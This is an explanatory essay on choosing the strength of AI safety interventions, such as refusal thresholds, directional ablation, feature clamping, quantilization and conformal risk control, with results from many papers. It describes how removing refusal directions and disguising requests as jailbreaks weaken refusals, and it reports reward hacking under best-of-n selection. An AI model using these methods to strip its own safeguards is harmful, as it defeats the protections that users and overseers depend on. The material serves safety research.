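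The September card reports both kinds of error for the model alone. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A looser refusal threshold would produce this pattern, but other differences between the models could also explain it. The safety instructions that Claude.ai places before the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so developers can adjust the threshold to some extent without retraining.

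Unlike an instruction, a refusal threshold can be adjusted numerically. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on answers that each began with one of two special tokens, one marking a refusal and the other a normal answer. The model learned to predict the right token first. At the start of each answer, the developer checks the probability of the refusal token and inserts that token if the probability exceeds a threshold T. Lowering T produces more refusals without retraining.

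They also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each type of request in a dataset called CoCoNot. Only one type concerns safety. Of the other four, "humanizing" requests treat the model as a person, such as by asking for its opinion, "indeterminate" ones have no settled answer, "incomplete" ones lack information or rest on a false premise, and "unsupported" ones ask for something the model can't do. The test had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. The last column of the table shows the share of those 379 that it wrongly refused.

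| Setting | Humanizing | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Safety | Unsupported | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, no threshold | 87.8% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 13.3% |
| One token, T = 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 94.8% | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, T = 0.1 for the first two types | 90.1% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 89.2% | 11.9% |

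With a single token, the lower threshold increased correct refusals of every type but wrongly refused about 36 more of the 379 harmless requests. With separate tokens, the researchers could target the two types with the lowest refusal rates, which added only about one wrongful refusal. Some of this advantage may be luck, because they chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to report the results. At the same threshold, the single token correctly refused more requests of every type except indeterminate ones, so a developer who cared mainly about missed refusals might still prefer the single token.

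Separate thresholds suit the cost rule well, since a wrong answer about a stock price and help with a weapon do very different amounts of harm. But the types of request overlap. When the researchers switched off the token for humanizing requests, the model still refused many of them as another type. A request for investment advice, for example, can look like a safety problem or a question about information the model doesn't have.

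The token's probability is also too inaccurate for the very low cutoffs that the cost rule gives for dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.12 between the stated probability and how often the model actually produced the refusal token, or 0.11 after a standard correction. That error is far larger than the difference between a cutoff of 0.01 and one of 0.0001. A developer can still set T by counting errors, but can't interpret it as a probability of harm. The researchers also assume that users are not trying to get around it.

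Better training data helped more than any threshold. Adding about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the forbidden ones cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 13.3% in the single-token model. Correct refusals fell by at most 6 points in three of the five types and did not fall in the other two.

The token doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. A language model acting as judge classified 46 of 323 answers that began with the token for a normal answer as refusals. In another experiment, on questions about recent events, no threshold brought the false positive rate below about 35%, because the model had learned to refuse from its other training data. To lower the rate further, a developer would have to retrain the model or edit the activations that lead it to refuse.

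## How much of a direction to remove

Developers usually edit those activations by directional ablation:

h ← h − λv(v·h)

Here v has length one, and λ is the share removed. Developers have to choose which layers and tokens to edit, whether to stop short of full removal (λ = 1), and what value counts as "none" of the direction, even though full removal seems to spare them the search for a coefficient.

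The same λ removes more of a direction in total when it is applied to the residual stream at more layers. Suppose a developer removes 10% of the direction at each of 20 layers, and no layer writes it back. Then 0.9²⁰ of it, or about 12%, is left. If the developer instead edited the model's weights so that every layer wrote 10% less of the direction, 90% would be left. At λ = 1 both approaches leave nothing, so a developer might not notice the difference until they try partial removal.

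### Removal to zero and removal to the mean

Suppose the activations at some layer have length 40. Fully removing v shifts an activation by 20% of its length if its component along v is 8, but by only 2.5% if the component is 1. Removal at the same λ therefore changes some inputs more than others, much as activation capping does.

Now suppose the average component over neutral prompts is 6. A shift of 2 would have brought the first input to neutral, so removal to zero overshoots. It also moves the second input further from neutral. Mean removal replaces zero with the neutral average m:

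h ← h − λv(v·h − m)

The table shows where the two inputs end up, with the size of the shift in brackets.

| Operation | Component of 8 | Component of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| To zero, λ = 1 | 0 (20%) | 0 (2.5%) |
| To zero, λ = 0.5 | 4 (10%) | 0.5 (1.25%) |
| To the mean, λ = 1 | 6 (5%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| To the mean, λ = 0.5 | 7 (2.5%) | 3.5 (6.25%) |

At λ = 1, both versions erase every difference between inputs along v. Compared with mean removal, removal to zero also adds the same shift of −6v to every token, including those in ordinary text. This shift is 15% of the activations' length. Partial removal keeps some of the difference between inputs, so later layers can still use it.

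Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found that the baseline mattered a great deal in one recurrent (non-transformer) language model. Setting the component along a refusal direction to zero produced strings of random characters, while setting it to its average over prompts that the model answers normally produced coherent text. They still had to inspect outputs to choose the layer, and a poor choice either did nothing or produced nonsense.

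Replacing a value with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Perhaps many of those units are usually inactive, which would make zero a common value and the average a rare one. A third option, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes in its comparisons, is to search for the constant that damages the model's predictions least. Like the mean, that constant depends on the prompts the developer uses.

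Mean removal can also be far from neutral for a particular input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and edited the one or two neurons that contributed most to each model's verdict. They measured a removal by how far it moved a neuron relative to the gap between the neuron's values on the two statements. For example, if a neuron has a value of 9 on the true statement and 8 on the false one, the midpoint is 8.5. Setting the neuron to its overall average of 6 puts it five times as far below that midpoint as the false statement does. In their data, mean removal was neutral on average but reached 5.1 on this scale for individual pairs.

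The effect of partial removal isn't proportional to λ either, because other parts of the model compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scaled down the attention heads that GPT-2 Small relies on to complete a sentence with the right name. Removing a quarter of their output caused 36% of the performance drop from full removal, while removing the last quarter added only 18%. Backup heads contributed more as the removal grew. Even full removal lowered the model's margin for the right name by only 9%, so a small effect at λ = 1 doesn't prove the removed part was unimportant. Neither experiment involved refusals, where compensation could be stronger or weaker.

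### Separating false refusals from true ones

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, made the first detailed attempt to reduce over-refusal by removing a direction. They built a false-refusal vector, f, from harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill the lights". Removing f from Llama-2-7B-Chat made the model answer every request in a hard set of such requests. But it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, because f overlapped with the direction for true refusals, t.

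Their remedy is to take the overlap out of f first:

f′ = f − k·t(t·f)

Here t has length one. They then scale f′ to length one and remove the activations' entire component along it. The strength parameter k, written λ in the paper, therefore does not set the share of that component they remove. A lower k leaves more of the true-refusal direction in f′, which makes the intervention stronger.

Suppose f has a component of 3 along t and a component of 4 perpendicular to t. For an activation entirely along t, removing f′ takes away none of the true-refusal signal at k = 1, 2% at k = 0.8, 8% at k = 0.6 and 36% at k = 0. As k falls from 1, the loss grows slowly at first and then faster, so a small reduction in k may be fairly safe even when a large one is not.

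The table shows the method's effect at k = 1. The first two columns give the share of requests each model complied with before and after.

| Model | Harmless but harmful-sounding | Harmful | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% | 52.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% | 47.6% → 47.2% |
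| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% | 53.6% → 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | 63.8% → 63.4% |

The benefit is large, and the measured side effects are small. However, the harmful test had only 128 requests. The increase for Llama 2 7B, from about 2 to 7 requests, could be due to chance, but a test this small would often miss a real tripling. The MMLU scores stayed stable partly because the researchers discarded any candidate vector that changed the model's first-token probabilities by more than 0.2 nats.

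Wang and colleagues then lowered k in steps. Compliance rose for both harmless and harmful requests, while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at k = 1. At 0.8 it said it was happy to help but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave instructions. But at 0.6 it also agreed to help build a browser extension that would charge shoppers different prices based on their ethnicity, which it had refused to do at 0.8.

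For three of the four models in the sweep, the researchers recommend values of k between 0.8 and 1. Llama 2 13B kept refusing harmful requests at lower values, so they consider those values safe for that model. A developer can't assume that the effect changes smoothly between two tested values, because the method selects the most effective vector again at each k. In Llama 3 8B, the selected vector moved to a much later layer as k rose from 0 to 0.6.

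No value of k helps much if over-refusal has no single direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for true refusals was nearly the same across tasks, while the direction for false refusals differed between, for example, translating a text and analysing its sentiment. Removing the general refusal direction cut false refusals from 55% to 25%, but cut correct refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. A method with a separate correction for each task eliminated the false refusals but still lowered correct refusals to 30%. That is a large drop, though the tests were small and run only once.

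*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise found that different types of refusal share a large common component, so removing it reduces wanted refusals along with unwanted ones. People can also use this kind of editing to deliberately weaken a model's refusals.

### Clamping a feature to increase refusals

A developer can also hold a direction at a high value instead of removing it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 24,576. The researchers found a feature that increased refusals and clamped it, replacing its natural value with a constant on every token. Clamping the feature at 12 raises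 it by 12 on a token where it was at 0, and by 3 on a token where it was already at 9.

| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers describe a clamp of 10 as balanced and 12 as suitable where safety comes first. But raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased correct refusals by only 5 points, while wrongful refusals rose by 28 points and maths accuracy halved. Simply instructing the model to consider safety kept its MMLU score at 68.0% and made it slightly more resistant to multi-turn attacks than the clamp at 12 did. However, the instruction raised refusals of harmful requests only to 69.5%, and on another test it led the model to wrongly refuse more harmless requests than either clamp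 did.

Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower benchmark scores, because the researchers found no case where the steered model refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, it instead became much more likely to choose answer C. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could lower accuracy even further, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping features this hard, whatever they represent. A test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar tradeoff at a clamp of only 2.5, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1%. Clamp values, like raw steering coefficients, therefore can't be compared across models.

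Removal may do less damage because it can't take away more of a direction than is present, whereas a clamp can push a feature far beyond its usual range. Wang and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry. Adding the true-refusal vector to restore caution made Llama 2 7B safer but worsened its reasoning, knowledge and prediction of ordinary text.

### The cost that ordinary checks miss

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether an intervention changes only what it is meant to change, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three parts:

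- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as knowledge and maths.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour that should stay the same does so. When the aim is to reduce over-refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity:** that related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, such as a jailbreak added to a harmful request.

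They tested five methods for reducing over-refusal on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the jailbreak test, they combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Wang and colleagues' method. "Answered" is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered. The last two columns give a safety score based on an AI judge's ratings.

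| Model | Answered | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

A developer who checked only the first three columns would conclude that the method had almost no side effects. With jailbreaks, the method reduced safety in all four models, as did every other method, by 5 to 30 points. General abilities mostly held up. Safety on plain harmful requests did too, except that some methods lowered it by 7 to 10 points on the two Llama models.

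Goyal and Daumé suggest this happens because a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, which in their plots moves its activations towards those of harmless requests. An intervention that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region then makes it more willing to answer the disguised request too. Including examples of correct refusals when building the vectors made little difference, perhaps because none of the requests in those examples were disguised.

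The 2,500 test prompts reuse the same 25 jailbreaks, so they provide less evidence than 2,500 independent prompts would. Still, the results are consistent across models and methods, which makes them unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the loss is less certain for other attacks and for larger models.

How the researchers set the strength may have contributed. They searched for the setting with the highest compliance on harmless requests minus compliance on harmful ones. This score treats helping with one harmful request as being as bad as refusing one harmless request, though most developers would consider it much worse. The score also ignores jailbreaks. Methods that answered more harmless requests tended to lose more robustness, so a weaker setting might have been safer, but the results don't include tests of different strengths under attack. Adding jailbreaks to the search would help,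 although Goyal and Daumé warn that a strength tuned on known attacks may not protect against new ones. A developer could check for this by keeping whole families of jailbreaks out of the search and using them only to test the final setting.

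## Rules for choosing when some costs are unmeasured

Holding back some jailbreaks for a final test helps only because someone thought to test for jailbreaks. Other side effects will have no test, so a developer must make assumptions about them to choose the intervention's strength. Different reasonable assumptions can lead to very different strengths.

### Five rules and one table

Suppose a developer can set an intervention's strength s from 0 to 4 and expresses every benefit and cost in the same unit. The unmeasured cost is θs², and the developer knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the developer's net gain and the best net gain available for the true θ.

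| Strength | Benefit | Measured cost | Unmeasured cost | Net gain if θ = 0 | Net gain if θ = 1 | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 to 9 | 8 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 0 to 16 | 9 | −7 | 10 |

The simplest rule is a hard limit on measured cost. If the limit is 4, the developer chooses strength 4, which gives the largest benefit within the limit, but the net gain could be anywhere from −7 to 9. Raj's confidence-bound selection is a careful version of this rule. The rule assumes that unmeasured costs stay small whenever measured ones do, but this did not seem to hold for maths in Raj's tests.

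A developer willing to put probabilities on θ can instead maximise the expected net gain. If θ averages 0.25, strength 3 is best, with an expected net gain of 8 − 9 × 0.25 = 5.75. But the choice depends heavily on that average. Strength 4 is best if the average is below 0.14, strength 3 from there up to 0.4, strength 2 up to 0.67 and strength 1 above that. Two careful developers with little evidence about θ could easily disagree about the average by enough to choose different strengths.

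Planning for the worst case means assuming θ = 1 and choosing strength 1, for a net gain of 3. This requires no probabilities, only a believable upper limit on θ. If θ could be as high as 5, strength 1 could lose 1, and strength 0 would be the best choice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this extreme, in which a decision-maker stays safe by never acting and so gets no practical use from the predictions. It contrasts this with the opposite extreme of maximising expected utility and accepting a significant chance of a bad outcome.

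Minimax regret falls between the two. The developer picks the strength with the smallest maximum regret, shown in the last column, which is strength 2. Its regret is at most 3, when θ is 0 and strength 4 would have gained 9 instead of 6. Unlike the worst-case rule, minimax regret counts benefits lost through caution. However, adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. If the developer adds a strength 5, with a net gain of 12 at best and −13 at worst, the maximum regret at strength 2 rises to 6, and the rule picks strength 3 instead.

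The last rule is to start at strength 1, raise it one step at a time while monitoring, and step back when the net gain falls. If the true value of θ is 0.5 and monitoring detects all the harm, the developer tries strength 3, sees the net gain drop from 4 to 3.5, and returns to 2. If monitoring detects only a quarter of the harm, every step looks like an improvement, and the developer ends at strength 4 with a true net gain of 1. The rule therefore assumes that harm appears quickly, grows gradually and can be undone, which is plausible for an irritating tone but not for help with a weapon.

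A cautious developer starts a classifier with a strict cutoff, like the one Claude Fable 5 had at launch. Monitoring may never detect the harm from relaxing that cutoff.

### Limiting every cost at once

Another approach avoids guessing θ by limiting how far the intervention can change the model's choices. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, summarises an early proposal of this kind by Jessica Taylor, then one of its researchers. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions from a reference distribution by a score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.1 and a language model as the reference, it would pick randomly from the best-scoring 10% of the model's answers.

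The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let Q(y) be the probability of answer y in the reference model, and P(y) its probability after quantilizing. Answers outside the top fraction drop to zero, and the rest grow by a factor of at most 1/q to fill the gap:

P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q

Multiplying both sides by any cost c(y) that is never negative, and adding up over all answers, gives

E_P[c] ≤ E_Q[c]/q

At q = 0.1, no expected cost can exceed ten times its level in the reference model. This limit applies even to costs that nobody has named, so it suits unmeasured side effects. The developer only needs to believe that the reference model is acceptable on average, and a long record of ordinary use can support that belief.

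Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result in a form that helps with choosing q. If the score overstates true performance by at most k on average in the reference distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_P[score] − k/q

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score in the top fraction q is then 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), so a single estimate about existing behaviour sets the strength. For k = 0.005, this gives q = 0.1 and a guaranteed performance of 0.9. If the hidden cost is four times as large, q doubles to 0.2 and the guarantee falls to 0.8.

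The guarantee depends on the score mainly overstating performance. Carey shows that if the score could also understate performance without limit, only imitating the reference would have any guarantee. In his experiments, quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise a flawed score in all three simulated control tasks. They clearly beat imitation in only one, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. This is consistent with the theory, since the guaranteed minimum can be well below what imitation achieves, but it shows that the guarantee is a poor predictor of actual performance.

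MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q can compound, so if q = 0.1 at every step, a harmful plan that needs six particular choices in a row can become up to a million times as likely. A developer should therefore apply q to whole answers or whole tasks, not to each token.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. The selected answer must be one of the n candidates, and the chance that a given answer appears among them is at most n times its original probability. So P(y) ≤ nQ(y), and the expected value of any non-negative cost can grow by at most a factor of n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same factor using a family of divergences that includes KL. The limiting case of that family measures the largest ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give the same answer. If the original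 model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-16 does so at most 16 times in 10,000.

Harm can rise with the number of candidate answers, n, even when a system uses a safety filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard candidates a learned filter flags as unsafe and then pick the highest-scoring one left. A few unsafe answers get past the filter, and as n grows, they are more likely to outrank every safe candidate. Limiting how strongly selection can favour rare answers stops this effect from growing with n, but can't remove the unsafe answers that the filter missed.

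The proxy score won't reveal the problem. By that score, the selected answer beats a random one with probability n/(n + 1), but the shortfall in true reward can grow with √n (*Privacy Without Regret*, 2026). One remedy is the softer version of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues tested. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision. Very soft selection lost most of the improvement over the unsteered model, so the degree of softness also has to be chosen.

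### What a KL limit can and cannot contain

For costs between 0 and 1, a limit on KL divergence also limits the damage. Take any event, such as a harmful answer, with probability b in the original model and a in the new one. Sorting all answers into "harmful" and "harmless" can only lower the divergence between the models, so

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL

The left-hand side is at least 2(a − b)². Both expressions are zero, with zero slope, at a = b. As a changes, the second derivative of the left-hand side is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never below 4, and the second derivative of 2(a − b)² is exactly 4. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

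a − b ≤ √(KL/2)

The limit also applies to the average of any cost that lies between 0 and 1, because that average equals the chance that the cost exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

For a cost between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an increase of at most 0.1, and 0.5 nats an increase of at most 0.5. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative because the cost can never rise by more than that. Models reach 2 nats easily because divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per token gets there after 200 tokens. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the divergence of best-of-n is an upper bound, and this bound passes 2 nats at about n = 19.

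A developer who has measured b can get a much tighter limit by using the inequality before the simplification. If the original model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, the tighter limit at 0.02 nats is 1.2%, compared with 10.1% from Pinsker's inequality. Even at 2 nats, the tighter limit is 39%.

Some costs have no upper limit, such as the money an AI agent could lose. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality covers these. For any t > 0,

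E_P[c] ≤ (KL + ln E_Q[exp(tc)])/t

The proof uses only the fact that the KL divergence between P and a distribution proportional to Q · exp(tc) is never negative. If the cost is normally distributed in the original model with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t limits the increase to σ√(2KL). At a KL divergence of two nats, the cost can therefore increase by up to two standard deviations.

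If the cost is heavy-tailed, however, exp(tc) grows faster than the chance of a large cost shrinks, so the average E_Q[exp(tc)] is infinite for every positive t, and so is the bound. A tighter inequality would not help, because a tiny divergence can allow an enormous expected cost, as in Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic Goodhart.

A cap on the probability ratio avoids this problem. Suppose the chance that a cost exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average cost is then 1.5, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise it to at most 15, whereas no KL limit would put an upper bound on the average cost.

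Training with a KL penalty also has a ratio cap if it reaches its optimum and rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no answer's probability can then grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 72 billion at β = 0.04, a typical published value. *MONA* (2025) raises the more basic objection that distance from the original model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. The bounds don't require such a connection, but only because they allow for the worst case, in which all of the change goes into harm.

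### Conformal risk control

When a developer can name a cost and collect labelled examples of it, much tighter guarantees are available. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use one called conformal risk control. The procedure for choosing a strength s is short:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and B that never rises as s increases.
2. Collect n labelled examples like those the system will meet, and calculate the average loss R(s) at each strength.
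3. Add one imaginary example with the worst possible loss, B.
4. Choose the lowest strength at which the new average is within the limit L, so that (nR(s) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ L.

With a limit of 1%, 999 examples and a loss of 1 for each failure, the chosen strength can fail on at most 9 examples. With fewer than 99 examples, no strength qualifies, because the imaginary failure alone exceeds the limit.

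The imaginary example stands in for the next real one. If the next real example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely, its expected loss is at most L. This expectation averages over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a setting whose expected loss exceeds L.

Overman and Bayati use the method to decide when a helpful "Primary" model should hand over to a more cautious "Guardian". The strength of the intervention is a gap in the Primary's scores. Suppose the Primary scores three possible actions at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. With a gap of 0.2, the top action is far enough ahead for the Primary to take it. With a gap of 0.4, all three are in contention and the Guardian picks one. The loss is how far the best action still in contention falls below the best of all possible actions on the Guardian's scores.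 The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harms the Guardian can't recognise.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied the closely related method of conformal prediction to email filters. They scored 2,000 legitimate emails, and gave each new email a p-value:

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high)/2,001

Flagging emails with p ≤ 0.01 keeps the expected false positive rate at or below 1%. An email meets this threshold if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high.

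With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, an ordinary cutoff meant to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0%. The conformal cutoff reduced this to 0.8%, but recall, the share of unwanted emails caught, fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails are unwanted, then for every 10,000 emails the conformal cutoff wrongly flags about 314 fewer legitimate ones and misses about 13 more unwanted ones. By the cost-ratio rule, this change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The conformal guarantee takes the 1% limit as given, so it can't be used to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

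The method also doesn't make the scorer better at telling emails apart. Claude used only 11 different scores, so the cutoff could move only in large jumps. GPT-4o used 10, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, a level Bista and colleagues consider unusable. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%.

### Learn-then-test

Conformal risk control needs a loss that only rises or only falls as the setting increases, and many side effects of steering do not behave this way. Learn-then-test works without this requirement. The developer fixes a list of candidate settings and treats each as unsafe until the data show otherwise. They calculate an upper confidence limit on each setting's failure rate, discard the settings whose limit is too high, and choose the most useful of the rest.

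Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, used this to choose the instructions for a language model that screens requests for attacks. They wanted 90% confidence that the chosen prompt missed no more than a set share of attacks. Testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so they used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 10% chance of error by 20 and testing each prompt at 0.5%. This makes each prompt harder to certify. With 200 attacks and a 10% limit on misses, a prompt tested alone could miss 14 and still be certified, but each of 20 prompts could miss only 9.

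Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new test data, but a fixed list of prompts produced no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings. A second method, which rewrites prompts in response to the results, found one in all 12. It reveals only limited information about the certification data, so the guarantee still holds. On one dataset, loosening the limit from 10% to 30% raised the share of harmless requests let through from 58% to 86%.

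Strength parameters have a natural order, so a developer can often avoid the correction for multiple tests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest cutoff, tests each one in order at the full permitted chance of error, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if it wrongly passes the first unsafe one it tests, which happens with at most the permitted probability. This is a formal version of raising the strength step by step, with the advantage that the early steps are tested on stored examples instead of on users.

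### When no certificate is possible

Kotte also shows that some targets are out of reach for any method that only decides which answers to release. Suppose a model's average loss is μ, the largest possible loss is M, and the limit is L. If μ is above L, the system must withhold at least

(μ − L)/(M − L)

of its answers. With a loss of 24%, a limit of 10% and M = 1, that is 15.6%. Even a perfect filter that removed 15.6 complete failures from every 100 answers would leave 8.4 among the remaining 84.4, which is exactly 10%. Real filters also withhold good answers, so they need to withhold more. Across 716 combinations of model, task, score and strict limit, the most successful of three methods certified only 80.

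A developer can also have too little data to certify a system that does meet its error limit. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many examples a developer needs for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group of users requires 179 examples, and 50 groups require 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups requires 13,407. Separate guarantees for groups such as biologists, chemists and students are therefore practical when the system's error rate is well below the limit, but not when it is close to it.

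### The objection about similar data

One objection is that such a certificate covers only one chosen loss on data like the sample, while the problem is costs that nobody measured. The proponents accept much of this. Bista and colleagues say they offer no guarantee about recall, attackers or fairness between groups, and Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the mix of attacks can void their guarantee.

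Changes in the data are a practical problem even without attackers. Bista and colleagues calibrated one filter on Enron emails and tested it on another collection, where it wrongly flagged 2.1% instead of the guaranteed 1%. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, they exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold as errors come in did no better at any of seven adjustment speeds.

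One reply is to quantify how much the data has changed. If the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the old data and the new, an error rate of at most L on the old data is at most L + ε on the new. This helps little when L is 1%, because a change affecting 1% of traffic can double the error rate, and ε is hard to measure.

Monitoring is a stronger reply. In all 16 of Kotte's transfers, a monitor stayed within the limit when it received the correct result for every answer, including withheld ones. It could gather evidence before releasing anything. Kotte proves that if the monitor receives error data only for released answers, no method that ever releases one can guarantee the limit against arbitrary changes. A developer who wants this protection must pay people to label answers that no user will see.

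Attackers make the objection much stronger for missed harm than for false positives. An attacker who disguises harmful requests can make the certified miss rate meaningless, but doesn't change the false positive rate, because people with harmless requests aren't trying to get blocked. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each attack. At least one variation got through 80% of the time with prompts from one ordinary optimiser, and at most 7% of the time with their most cautious certified prompt. The result is encouraging, but their certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

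With more examples, developers can also certify several losses at once, such as harmful compliance and lost accuracy in maths. This leaves fewer side effects unmeasured. For those still unmeasured, only the ratio caps offer a guarantee, and it is loose.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

The most common evidence of safety is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that could mean 1,000 failures daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

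The 3 in the rule of three becomes 6 if the developer tests 20 settings and applies the Bonferroni correction. Related trials, such as prompts that use the same jailbreak, provide less evidence than independent ones.

Multiplying the rule's upper bound by the ratio cap bounds the failure rate after an intervention. If the original model had no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is at most 0.1%, so best-of-16 has a rate of at most 1.6% on similar prompts. Testing the selected answers directly could lower that bound to 0.1%, but 3,000 trials would require generating 48,000 answers.

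## Reporting tradeoff curves

Even a correct bound can mislead a reader who doesn't know how many settings the developer tried or which tests they left out. The choice of settings, benchmarks and comparisons to report can make a method look better than it is, even when every number is accurate.

### Accurate figures that mislead

Sprejer and colleagues tested only one setting, and they call for the full tradeoff curve because we can infer little about stronger or weaker settings from a single favourable one.

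A sweep can also stop too early. If the text becomes incoherent at a coefficient of 6 and the sweep ends at 5, the method will appear to have no side effects. The main plots from Yang and colleagues end each curve where the target effect peaks, with the complete sweeps in an appendix. This is reasonable for choosing a setting, because going past the peak usually means more damage for less effect, but the damage just past the peak still matters to a developer whose customers may add instructions that strengthen the intervention's effect.

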